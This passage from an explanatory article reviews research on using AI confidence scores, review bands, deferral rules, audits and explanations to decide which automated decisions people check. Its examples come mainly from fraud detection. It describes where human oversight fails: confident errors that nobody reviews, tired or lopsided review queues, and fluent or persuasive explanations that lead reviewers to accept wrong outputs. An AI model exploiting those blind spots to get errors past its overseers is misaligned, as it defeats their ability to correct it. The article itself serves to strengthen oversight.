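The alternative is to estimate the success of the whole task directly and check that estimate separately at several points during the task. Lin and colleagues did this with four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a simple prediction based only on the step number, and pooling all the checkpoints hid overconfidence late in the tasks. Oh and colleagues tested token probabilities and stated confidence on simulated retail and telecom tasks with two models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5.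 The AUROC for predicting success or failure ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, which means many of the estimates were close to chance.

### When live data change

Whether a model is calibrated depends on both the model and the cases it is used on. A fraud model that was calibrated on last year's payments can be miscalibrated on this year's, even if the model hasn't changed. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, by Matta, Naphade and Zou, lists this dependence as one of the reasons why calibration alone is an insufficient test.

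The simplest change is in how common fraud is. Suppose fraudulent and genuine payments each look the same as before, but the share of fraud changes from π₀ to π₁. The odds of fraud at any given score then change by a fixed factor:

new odds = old odds × [π₁/(1 − π₁)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

If fraud falls from 5% of payments to 1%, the odds of fraud at a given score are multiplied by 0.19. A score of 0.87 corresponds to odds of 6.7, which fall to 1.28, or a probability of 56%. The analyst still sees 0.87, but 44 of every 100 payments with that score are now genuine, up from 13. The ranking of the payments has not changed, so the bank can correct the scores with the same formula once it has measured the new fraud rate.

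Rescaling is not enough if the signs of fraud change. Thieves who learn that foreign merchants attract attention may switch to domestic ones, and the model then scores their payments lower than many genuine ones. A correction that preserves the order of the scores cannot move these frauds up, so the bank has to retrain the model or give it new information. Payments unlike anything in the training data are another problem, because the softmax formula turns any raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and these probabilities do not show that a case is unfamiliar.

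Drift also weakens conformal sets, because it breaks their assumption of exchangeability. In the earlier example, the sets contained the truth for 94% of domestic payments and 54% of foreign ones. If foreign payments grow from a tenth of the total to half, the average falls from 90% to 74%, even though the model performs the same on each group. Lin and colleagues point out that exchangeability also fails within a single agent's task, because each step depends on the ones before it.

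Questions about events after a model's training data ended can test its confidence on new material. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don’t Know?* (2025) put 300 such questions, taken from the prediction market Kalshi, to five models. All five were overconfident. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest ECE, 0.120, while GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had 0.395. Only one model had a better Brier score than a forecast that always gave the base rate.

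Changing how a question is introduced can also affect how well confidence matches accuracy. In Lee's study, describing the texts as answers from a community-college biology final cut Claude Fable 5's accuracy from 94% to 69%. Its average confidence was 67% without that description and 68% across all four versions of the task, which suggests that confidence hardly changed. Neither study followed one system as its data drifted over months, so they show that confidence can be unreliable on unfamiliar input but not how quickly a bank's model would deteriorate.

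A bank can watch for drift by recomputing the ECE and the AUROC on recent payments, but the outcomes arrive late. A customer may take weeks to report a fraudulent charge, so the bank is checking its model against older conditions. The bank may never learn whether a blocked payment was genuine unless the customer complains or an investigator looks into the case. It therefore has the least evidence about blocked payments, which are the decisions its model was most confident about.

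## Using confidence to choose which decisions a person sees

When a system makes decisions too fast for a person to review them all, confidence estimates serve mainly to choose which cases a person sees. The system decides the cases where its confidence is high and escalates the rest.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, describe a large online merchant that uses a model's fraud scores to choose which payments analysts review. The model scores each payment from 0 to 1000. The merchant automatically approves payments that score below 500 (82.1% of the total) and rejects those above 617 (3.2%). Fraud analysts decide the payments in between, which are called the review band. An analyst can approve a payment, reject it, or escalate it to a senior colleague, who may research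 it further or contact the customer.

If the merchant handled 100,000 payments a day (an invented figure), its analysts would review about 14,700 of them. About 15% of the payments they review are fraudulent, so they would see roughly 2,200 frauds a day. Analysts who could see the score took an average of 51 seconds per payment, including a ten-minute allowance for each case they escalated, so a day's reviews would take about 210 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts.

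### Where to set the limits

In 1970 C. K. Chow published a rule that derives the limits of a review band from costs. Suppose a wrong automatic decision costs 1, a right one costs nothing, and a review costs *c*, which covers the analyst's time and the mistakes she makes. If the most likely answer has probability *p*, deciding automatically costs 1 − *p* on average. The system should therefore escalate the case when

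1 − p > c

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, meaning that a review costs 20% as much as an error. The system then decides alone if the probability of fraud is above 80% or below 20%, and escalates the cases in between to a person. If a review costs more than half as much as an error, the system never escalates a case with two possible answers, because the more likely answer always has a probability of at least 50%.

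In practice, missing a fraud and blocking a genuine payment rarely cost the same. After analysing the merchant's data and consulting its analysts, Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated that a missed fraud costs three times the payment's value. They estimated that blocking a genuine payment costs 0.8 times its value, based on a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times as much. If the probability of fraud is *q*, approving a payment costs 3*q* times its value on average, and blocking it costs 0.8(1 − *q*) times its value. If a review costs 0.2 times the payment's value, reviewing is the cheapest option when *q* is between 6.7% and 75%. This band starts far below 50% because missed frauds are expensive, which may be why most payments in the merchant's band are genuine.

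The general rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) also allows the cost of review to vary from case to case. A one-dollar review costs 20% of a five-dollar payment but only 1% of a hundred-dollar one, so the band should be much wider for large payments.

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues found the rule performed poorly when the estimates were far off and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A bank therefore needs good calibration if it sets its band by cost, but only good discrimination if it escalates as many cases as its analysts can handle, starting with the least certain.

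### The curve of error against coverage

Coverage is the share of cases the system decides without a person. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and should also lower the error rate among the cases that remain automatic. Plotting this error rate against coverage shows how much it falls as more cases go to review. If confidence ranks errors well, the error rate falls steeply as the first cases go to review. The curve is flat if confidence is unrelated to being right, because choosing cases by confidence is then no better than choosing them at random.

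*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) tested deferral on image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, and found that which pixels are deferred can matter more than how many. One rule deferred 25% of the pixels and reduced the error by 42.4%, while another deferred only 10.9% and reduced it by 48.8%, which still left about half the error.

To pick a point on the curve, a developer must know the error rate among outputs that nobody will review. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) have experts check a sample of outputs before deployment and use the results to set the score above which the system may release an answer. Their method provides a statistical guarantee on the error rate among released answers. Simpler rules, which released an answer after consistently high scores from an AI verifier, either exceeded the 5% error limit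 or automated at most 1.30% of the tasks.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the filter with about 2,000 online participants, who judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The language model GPT-4o supplied a calibrated probability that each statement was true. Under the best policy, the system decided alone when that probability was below 33% or above 69%.

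| Who decides | Share right |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

Filtering by confidence performed better than either full automation or having people decide every statement. It also cut the average human time per statement from 45 seconds to 20, counting automated statements as zero. Showing participants the probability for the statements they still had to judge added only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

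The filter worked because participants knew or could look up things the model did not know. Where the model was completely unsure, participants were right 62% of the time. An August 2026 revision of the paper estimates that with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best policy would still give people some of the statements but would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation.

### Learning to defer

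Chow's rule assigns a penalty to review but does not account for the person's chance of being right on a particular case. In 2018, David Madras and colleagues addressed this with learning to defer, which also estimates that chance. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) sets out the ideal rule for a team, which gives each case to the system or analyst most likely to be right.

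Learning to defer can reverse the decisions of a confidence filter because it also considers how likely the analyst is to be right. Suppose a filter escalates every fraud case on which the model's confidence is below 80%. If the model is 90% likely to be right about a case, the filter leaves the decision to the model, even if an analyst who knows that kind of fraud would be right 97% of the time. If the model is 60% likely to be right, the filter escalates the case, even if the analyst would be right at most 55% of the time. Learning to defer would escalate the first case and leave the second to the model.

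The method needs a record of how analysts decided past cases and whether they were right. Many versions require every analyst's decision on every training case, which few companies have. The version by Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, needs only one analyst's decision per case. It also limits how many cases each analyst receives, because otherwise the ideal rule might send every case to the best analyst. In simulated fraud reviews with nine artificial analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. A program generated the analysts' mistakes, so the result does not show how well the method would predict the mistakes of real people.

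Some versions train the model and the deferral rule together, so that the model specialises in the cases it will keep. Alves and colleagues advise against this in practice because such a model performs worst on the cases it usually defers, and it would have to decide those cases whenever too few analysts were on shift.

When an agent acts over many steps, the system must also escalate in time. Lin and colleagues point out that a confidence score at the final step comes too late to prevent a failure. They argue that the decision to step in should depend on whether doing so now would change the outcome. The probability of failure is not enough to determine this, because an agent may be very likely to fail at a task that no person could rescue either.

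### Confident errors that nobody reviews

The main weakness of a confidence filter is that reviewers don't see the errors the system makes with high confidence. Suppose a system makes a million decisions and escalates the 10,000 with the lowest confidence scores. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors in those 10,000, they still miss every error in the other 990,000.

| | Decisions | Share wrong | Errors | Errors removed |
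|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided automatically | 990,000 | 0.5% | 4,950 | 0 |
| Escalated | 10,000 | 30% | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 0.8% | 7,950 | 2,400 |

Review removes 30% of the errors. Reviewers miss another 600, and the remaining 4,950 are in cases nobody reviews, so feature attributions cannot help catch them. Even perfect reviewers would remove only 38% of the errors, so better training or explanations can achieve little more.

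The filter still finds far more errors than random selection would, since ten thousand cases picked at random would contain about 80 errors instead of 3,000. The confidence estimates may also be accurate. If the system reports 99.5% confidence for each automatic decision, it is perfectly calibrated on those decisions, yet most of its errors still fall outside the review band because nearly all of its decisions do.

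The merchant's analysts also receive some payments from outside the band, selected by client-specific rules and amounting to 6.2% of the transactions in the dataset. Rules that do not depend on the score can catch a payment that the model confidently misjudged, but only if someone anticipated that kind of error.

### What a random audit adds

In a random audit, people check a random sample of the automatic decisions, whatever their confidence. If auditors check 2,000 of the 990,000 and recognise every error, they will find about ten. From ten errors, the company can estimate with 95% confidence that the error rate is between 0.24% and 0.92%, or between 2,400 and 9,100 errors. Without the audit, it might have no estimate. The audit is particularly informative about blocked payments, because the company otherwise seldom learns their true outcomes.

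The audit finds only ten of the 4,950 errors, so it directly corrects very few. It can also miss a rare fault. If a software bug spoils 100 of the 990,000 decisions, a sample of 2,000 has only an 18% chance of including any of them. Auditors who find no errors can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 0.15%, which could still mean almost 1,500 errors. Auditors will also approve the model's mistakes if they are prone to the same ones, for instance because they rely on the same incomplete records.

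Audits matter more if the system adjusts its own review band. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns how reliable each confidence level is, but receives the right answer only for cases it escalates. Suppose it escalates ten cases at one level and, by luck, its answers to all ten are right. If it then treats that level as always right, it stops escalating such cases and never receives the evidence that would correct the error.

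The method uses a cautious lower estimate of the model's accuracy at each confidence level. In a run of 50,000 cases, ten right answers out of ten count as an accuracy of only 27%, and a hundred out of a hundred as 88%. The system therefore escalates more cases at first and fewer as evidence accumulates. However, once it stops escalating cases at a given level, it again receives no answers for them from a person. The method also assumes that accuracy at each level stays constant, and only an audit or a later complaint will reveal a change.

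### The limits of reviewer capacity

Widening the review band shows people more errors but leaves the same staff less time for each case. In the example of a million decisions, suppose the next 10,000 cases in order of confidence are 5% wrong. Escalating them too would raise the number of errors reviewers see from 3,000 to 3,500 and halve the time per case. If the share of errors reviewers catch then falls from 80% to below 69%, they will remove fewer errors than before. Each added case is also less likely to be wrong than the last, so at some point widening the band makes the system worse.

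Alternatively, cases can wait for a reviewer. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Gocmen and colleagues at Facebook, 2021) treats content review by thousands of people as a queueing problem. The system in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) must balance three losses: misclassified posts, harm from posts nobody reviews, and delay for posts that wait. Earlier deferral methods assigned a fixed penalty to each review and assumed that reviewers answered immediately.

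Saketos and colleagues show that the best threshold then depends on the length of the queue. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a reviewer finishes one case every two minutes on average, no new cases arrive, and each minute of waiting does 1% as much harm as an error. Escalating a case then adds 2% of the harm of an error if the queue is empty and 22% if ten cases are ahead of it. Ignoring the cost of the review itself, the system should escalate a case with a 10% chance of error when the queue is empty and decide it automatically when ten are waiting. New arrivals would increase the harm from escalating a case, because they would have to wait too.

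This is efficient on average but hard to defend to an individual customer, whose chance of a human review depends on how busy the analysts are. In tests on mathematical and medical questions answered by language models, accounting for the queue greatly reduced costs when review was slow. The experts in these tests were always right, so the results do not cover hurried reviewers who make mistakes.

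#### Tired reviewers and lopsided queues

Most deferral methods also assume that a person is as accurate on the last case of a shift as on the first. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead models a reviewer whose accuracy rises during a short warm-up, peaks, and then declines as reviewed cases accumulate. In one example, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and can fall to 70%. The system learns to reserve escalation for hard cases and to decide more cases itself as the reviewer tires.

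On four sets of images, this method was more accurate than the alternatives at every level of coverage. But the reviewers were simulated. Their fatigue followed the same kind of curve the system had learned from, and they did not recover during a session. The study therefore shows that accounting for fatigue improves accuracy if fatigue follows a known pattern, but not how quickly a fraud analyst's accuracy declines or whether a break would restore it.

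Reviewers' accuracy can also depend on which cases the filter selects. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that three deferral methods disproportionately escalated cases from whichever class was rare in the training data. They also had 226 people classify 150 images of galaxies as "smooth" or "non-smooth", without feedback. Participants correctly identified 79% of smooth galaxies when these made up a tenth of the images, 72% when they made up half, and 62% when they made up nine tenths.

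People were thus worse at the class they saw most often. Pesenti and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants expected a more even mix. After a long run of identical answers, participants switched to the other answer and were more often wrong when they did. Earlier studies of baggage screening and mammography found instead that observers missed targets because the targets were rare. It is unclear which effect would dominate among fraud analysts, who are trained and know roughly how much fraud to expect. In either case, a bank cannot assume that its analysts' accuracy on a balanced test will hold for the cases its filter selects.

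### Unequal effects across groups

A filter can raise the average accuracy of automatic decisions while lowering it for some groups of people. Suppose a model decides 1,000 payments by customers from one region and gets 100 wrong, 80 of them with high confidence. If the filter escalates the 300 least certain payments, it removes 280 right decisions and only 20 wrong ones. The accuracy of the remaining automatic decisions for this group falls from 90% to 88.6%.

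Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this kind of effect in models tested on five sets of photographs, X-rays and texts. In these sets, an irrelevant feature usually accompanied the right answer. For example, patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube. It then tends to fail on patients who have the fluid but no tube, including the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. The models made disproportionately many confident errors on the groups where their accuracy was lowest, and a confidence filter does not send those errors to a person.

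On all five datasets, average accuracy among the automatic decisions rose as the models escalated more cases. The worst-off group's accuracy fell on one dataset, both rose and fell on three, and rose more slowly than other groups' on the fifth. On that fifth dataset, a task about pairs of sentences, escalating half the cases raised the worst-off group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

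Jones and colleagues largely avoided the problem by training models to be about equally accurate for every group before any filtering. Filtering then improved accuracy for all groups. This approach requires knowing each person's group during training, and a bank may not have that information or may not be allowed to use it. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that a fairness method by Madras and colleagues needs group information even when the system is in use.

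A filter can escalate cases at the same rate for every group and still treat the groups unequally. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict how pupils will answer mathematics questions and decline to predict in about 20% of cases. The rate was between 19% and 22% for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender. It rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger school years to 22–29% in the older ones, probably because the questions were harder. If a person reviewed every declined case, these rates would show how much review each group received, but not how many confident errors in each group went unreviewed.

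In fraud detection, this problem can directly harm customers. *FiFAR* (2023), a dataset for testing deferral in fraud review, builds on records of bank-account applications. Models trained on those records tend to raise more false fraud alerts for clients aged 50 and over. If the false alerts fall in the review band, these clients wait longer, but an analyst may clear them. If the alerts score above the band, the bank refuses these clients an account without an analyst seeing the case.

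A small random audit may not reveal this either. If a group accounts for 2% of automatic decisions, a sample of 2,000 contains about 40 of its cases. Even if the group's error rate is 2%, four times the average in the earlier example, the auditors should expect to find at most one error. To compare groups, a bank has to draw a separate, larger sample from each small group.

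## Experiments with people who had time to think

A person still has to decide the doubtful cases that a review band sends her, and confidence scores and feature attributions are worth showing only if they help her decide better. Researchers have mostly tested this with volunteers who had no deadline. Such an experiment needs three groups: people who work alone, people who see the system's output, and people who see the output with an explanation or a confidence score. Without the second group, researchers can't tell whether the aid helped or the output alone would have helped just as much.

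*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) used all three groups. People who saw an AI's predictions were slightly more confident than people who worked alone, but adding an explanation did not measurably raise confidence or accuracy.

The results of these experiments also depend on how accurate the AI is. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier studies in which AI with explanations helped people, but the AI alone would have done better. In one of them, people recognised deceptive reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with AI help, while the AI alone recognised them 87% of the time. Participants in such an experiment would do best by copying the AI, so any display that makes them copy it more will look like a good explanation.

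### Why right and wrong outputs need separate counts

An explanation can leave overall accuracy unchanged while making a person much worse at catching errors. In a hypothetical example, a system chooses between two answers and is right in 80 of 100 cases. Because there are only two answers, anyone who rejects a wrong output gives the right one.

| What the person sees | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Final decisions right |
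|---|---|---|---|
| Output alone | 64 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 76 |
| Output and explanation | 72 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 76 |

Overreliance has doubled from 40% to 80%, but the final score is the same. In general, if the system is right with probability *q*, and people accept a share *a* of its right outputs and a share *b* of its wrong ones, their accuracy is

*qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*)

The more accurate the system, the less its wrong outputs affect overall accuracy. If the system were right 90% of the time and acceptance rates stayed the same, the explanation would raise overall accuracy from 78% to 83%, even though people would catch only two errors in ten instead of six. An overseer's job is to catch those errors, so the share of wrong outputs accepted is the more important result for oversight.

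### Confidence scores against attributions

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction first. Some then saw the AI's prediction and could switch to it, while others had to decide whether to delegate the case to the AI without seeing its prediction. Half of each group also saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the AI was right about similar people.

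When participants saw the confidence scores, they turned to the AI much more often if its confidence was above 80%, whereas without the scores they turned to it about equally often whatever its confidence. But the scores did not improve their final accuracy. The AI was right in 75% of the cases and the participants in 65%, and the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. A low score gave participants reason to distrust the AI, but their own answers in those cases were no better.

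In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the score with a bar chart of SHAP values. The chart did not lead people to trust confident predictions more than doubtful ones, and it did not raise accuracy. Only nine people saw it, too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for a much larger test, with about 100 participants per group after screening. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. For the reviews, some groups saw highlights on the words that LIME identified as most influential, and others saw passages picked by a researcher. For the LSAT questions, a researcher wrote a short argument for each answer.

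On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw LIME's highlights reached 88%. In all three tasks, no form of explanation significantly improved on the recommendation with confidence. But every group with AI help saw the confidence score, so the experiment can't separate the score's contribution to the gain from the recommendation's.

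Explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the answer was right. When the answer was wrong, explanations made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the LSAT, but on the book reviews, people who saw highlights did 5% better than people who saw only the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on the book reviews unaided and then learned to rely on it less.

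The confidence score was also unusually informative in this experiment. For each kind of review, the AI got eight of the 50 cases wrong, and seven of those eight were in the half where it was less confident. Someone who read that half more carefully would have examined nearly every error, so the highlights could add little. An explanation could help more where a system makes many confident errors, but Bansal and colleagues thought people might find those errors the hardest to identify.

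### Making people think before they see the explanation

If people accept explanations without examining them, a designer can try to make them think first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this, which they call cognitive forcing functions. One group had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise the decision. Another waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third saw it only after clicking a button.

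The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient in 75% of the meals. The table gives results for picking the ingredient, with the three forcing designs combined.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
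| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by a quarter, yet people still did far worse on meals where the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. Since a quarter of the scored meals came with a wrong suggestion, the figures imply that accuracy on the other meals fell from roughly 72% to 67%. The designs apparently made people more sceptical of good and bad suggestions alike, but people did catch more errors, which is the purpose of oversight.

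The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment, though often cited in support of making people decide first, does not show that this design works better than the other two. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy mental effort improved from 2% to 11% at getting both the ingredient and the substitute right, while other people's improvement, from 3% to 6%, was not statistically significant. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A bank that chose its screens based on analysts' preferences might therefore choose the one that leads them to miss the most errors.

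Deciding first can also make people cling to a wrong answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players in a tournament where each team agreed on an answer before seeing suggestions from two AI teammates. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct one 64.5% of the time. All the teams answered first, so the study didn't test whether they would have done better seeing the suggestions first. Another drawback of deciding first is that an overseer has to do the whole review herself before the aid appears.

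### Fluent explanations from language models

A language model can write a paragraph supporting any answer, including a wrong one. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge a model's answers from such paragraphs. In its experiments, 301 participants read questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They did not see the probability that the model assigned to the answer.

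The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o. People who read the models' explanations did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations conveyed little of the information in the probabilities. These readers were also overconfident in the models on multiple-choice questions.

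The researchers then varied the wording and length of the explanations. For the same answer, the model wrote that it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", in a long explanation, a short one or a single sentence without reasons. Readers believed answers more when the wording was confident or the explanation was longer, but longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence, and the evidence favoured no real difference.

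Because participants had seen the wordings at random, Steyvers and colleagues could estimate what would happen if the wording followed the model's confidence. They kept only the cases where the two matched, such as a "not sure" explanation for an answer the model gave a low probability. In those cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at identifying wrong answers. The result is a simulation, since nobody used a system that always matched its wording to its confidence. People might rely on the words more after learning that they were informative.

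Matching the wording helped participants judge the model, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. When they rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time and the model's 39%. As in the income experiment, people could learn when to doubt the model without knowing the right answer. An overseer who can hold the payment or call the customer is better placed, because she can act on a doubt without resolving it herself.

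The problem persists with newer models. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 students visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. Each student answered alone, then could revise after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a paragraph by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap from a specialised network.

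| Stage | Share right | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but no more confident. The explanation then raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. It also did not help them correct the AI. When a student had at first disagreed with a wrong AI answer, accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. The sample is small, but the staged design makes the comparison clearer because it records each student's answer to the same puzzle at each stage.

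#### Explanations written to persuade

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had GPT-4o predict people's incomes and whether students would pass a course. They asked it to explain each prediction neutrally, somewhat persuasively or extremely persuasively. The 320 participants each made 20 decisions and saw the predictions either with one style of explanation or alone.

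Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who read neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only its prediction. The extra agreement came largely from cases where the AI was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that analysis. Reliance on the AI fell somewhat with the most persuasive explanations, perhaps because their exaggerated language put readers off.

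Marusich and colleagues predicted that accuracy would fall as persuasion rose, but it did not. Even a plain, neutral explanation raised agreement with the AI. This result matters more for a bank, because a company's explanations can sway its analysts even when it does not intend to persuade them.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they gain by it. On their account, people have no reason to check an explanation if doing so takes as much effort as the task itself, but an explanation that makes checking much easier should reduce overreliance.

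A simplified version of the argument is that a person checks when

chance that the output is wrong × gain from correcting it > cost of checking

In the income experiment, people earned five cents for a right prediction and lost two for a wrong one, so correcting a wrong prediction was worth seven cents. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time, so even a perfect check was worth only 1.75 cents on average. Such a check would be worth 0.35 cents at a confidence of 95% and 3.15 cents at 55%. A confidence score can therefore help people choose which predictions to check, and a good explanation can make checking easier.

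Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits could be reached from the start, and a simulated AI suggested one, correctly in 80% of cases. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so they could spot the error just by following it.

In the first of five experiments, with 340 people, the path made no difference on small mazes, which are easy to solve unaided, and no clear difference on medium mazes, where the researchers had expected it to help. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced overreliance and appeared to raise accuracy. In the later experiments, overreliance was lower when the explanation was easier to check, for instance a drawn path instead of a list such as "left, up, right, up", and when correct answers earned more money.

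The maze experiments show that overreliance is not inevitable, but their explanations were unusual because they could prove an answer right, by showing a path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall. A line such as "new country, +0.38" offers no such proof, and it makes checking easier mainly if it leads the analyst to a record that could settle the case, such as the travel notice.

#### How the account fares against other results

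Cohen and colleagues' third experiment fits the account well. Eighty students answered LSAT questions with help from an AI that answered six of ten correctly. The explanations were either written by ChatGPT-5, which also made the predictions, or taken from Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

| What the students saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected it when it was wrong | Share right |
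|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Prediction and a written expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and a probability for each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model's explanation helped students whether its prediction was right or wrong, and only the students who read the explanation scored above the AI's 60%. An LSAT question is a short argument in words, so a reader can compare it with a written explanation line by line. A reader checking a written explanation of a visual puzzle has to translate the words back into shapes, which may take as much effort as solving the puzzle.

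But this interpretation came after the results, and the two experiments also differed in the AI model and the quality of its explanations. In a separate experiment with visual puzzles and 100 students, those who read the model's explanations corrected 16.2% of the model's mistakes, while those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%. The difference just missed statistical significance. On the LSAT, the probabilities were less useful because the model was often very confident in wrong answers. Each group in both experiments had only 20 students, and the LSAT experiment had no group that worked alone.

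The LSAT result also seems to contradict Bansal and colleagues, who found that explanations made people worse at correcting the AI on the same kind of question. But in their experiment a researcher wrote the explanations, supporting every answer, right or wrong, in the same concise tone. A model's explanation for a wrong answer may contain a visible gap that a careful writer would have smoothed over. Neither experiment tested this directly, but if it accounts for the different results, better-written explanations could make errors harder to catch.

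Gor and colleagues' trivia tournament offers some support for explanations that cite evidence the reader can check. When an AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question, players abandoned their own wrong answers 12% more often. But the explanations came from 16 AI systems built by different people, and nobody assigned them to teams at random, so the systems that cited clues may also have been better in other ways. Players were also drawn to the mere presence of quotations, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right. An AI that quotes the case file but reasons poorly from it could therefore mislead reviewers.

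Other results fit the account less well. Vasconcelos and colleagues class meal judgements like those Buçinca and colleagues used as tasks whose explanations are about as hard to check as the tasks themselves. Yet in that experiment, the AI made its mistakes by leaving the main ingredient off its list when it was visible in the photograph. Comparing the list with the photograph should not have taken much effort, but people who saw the list straight away got only 8% of their answers about those meals right.

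The effort of checking also cannot account for people accepting more wrong outputs with an explanation than without one, because someone who finds an explanation too tiresome to check could ignore it. The increases that Bansal and colleagues and Marusich and colleagues observed suggest that people also take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. The maze experiments were designed to keep such influences small, for example by calling the AI's answers "suggestions" and reminding people that they could reject them. A real screen may produce both effects at once, so an explanation probably needs to be easy to check in order to help, but that may not be enough.

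### Showing people a set of possible answers

A conformal prediction set lists the answers that remain plausible at a chosen error rate. It conveys uncertainty through its length instead of a percentage, with a long list indicating a hard case. In a preregistered trial published in 2024, Jesse Cresswell and colleagues found that people were more accurate with conformal sets than with lists of fixed length. Both kinds of list contained the correct answer equally often, so the benefit came from varying the length with the difficulty of the case.

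Dongping Zhang and colleagues found more mixed results the same year in a large online image-labelling experiment. On easy images, prediction sets did no better than showing the model's top guess or a fixed number of guesses, and sometimes did worse. Prediction sets were most useful on images unlike the training data, especially when the sets were small. This is encouraging for oversight, although the guarantee behind conformal sets does not hold for such images.

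Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez tested a stricter design with 2,751 participants. People who had to choose from a set of suggested answers did better than people who could also choose an answer outside it. The restriction stops people from choosing a wrong answer when the set contains the correct one, but it also limits their accuracy. If the set contains the correct answer in 95% of cases, people restricted to it can be right in at most 95% of cases. Smaller sets are easier to choose from but contain the correct answer less often.

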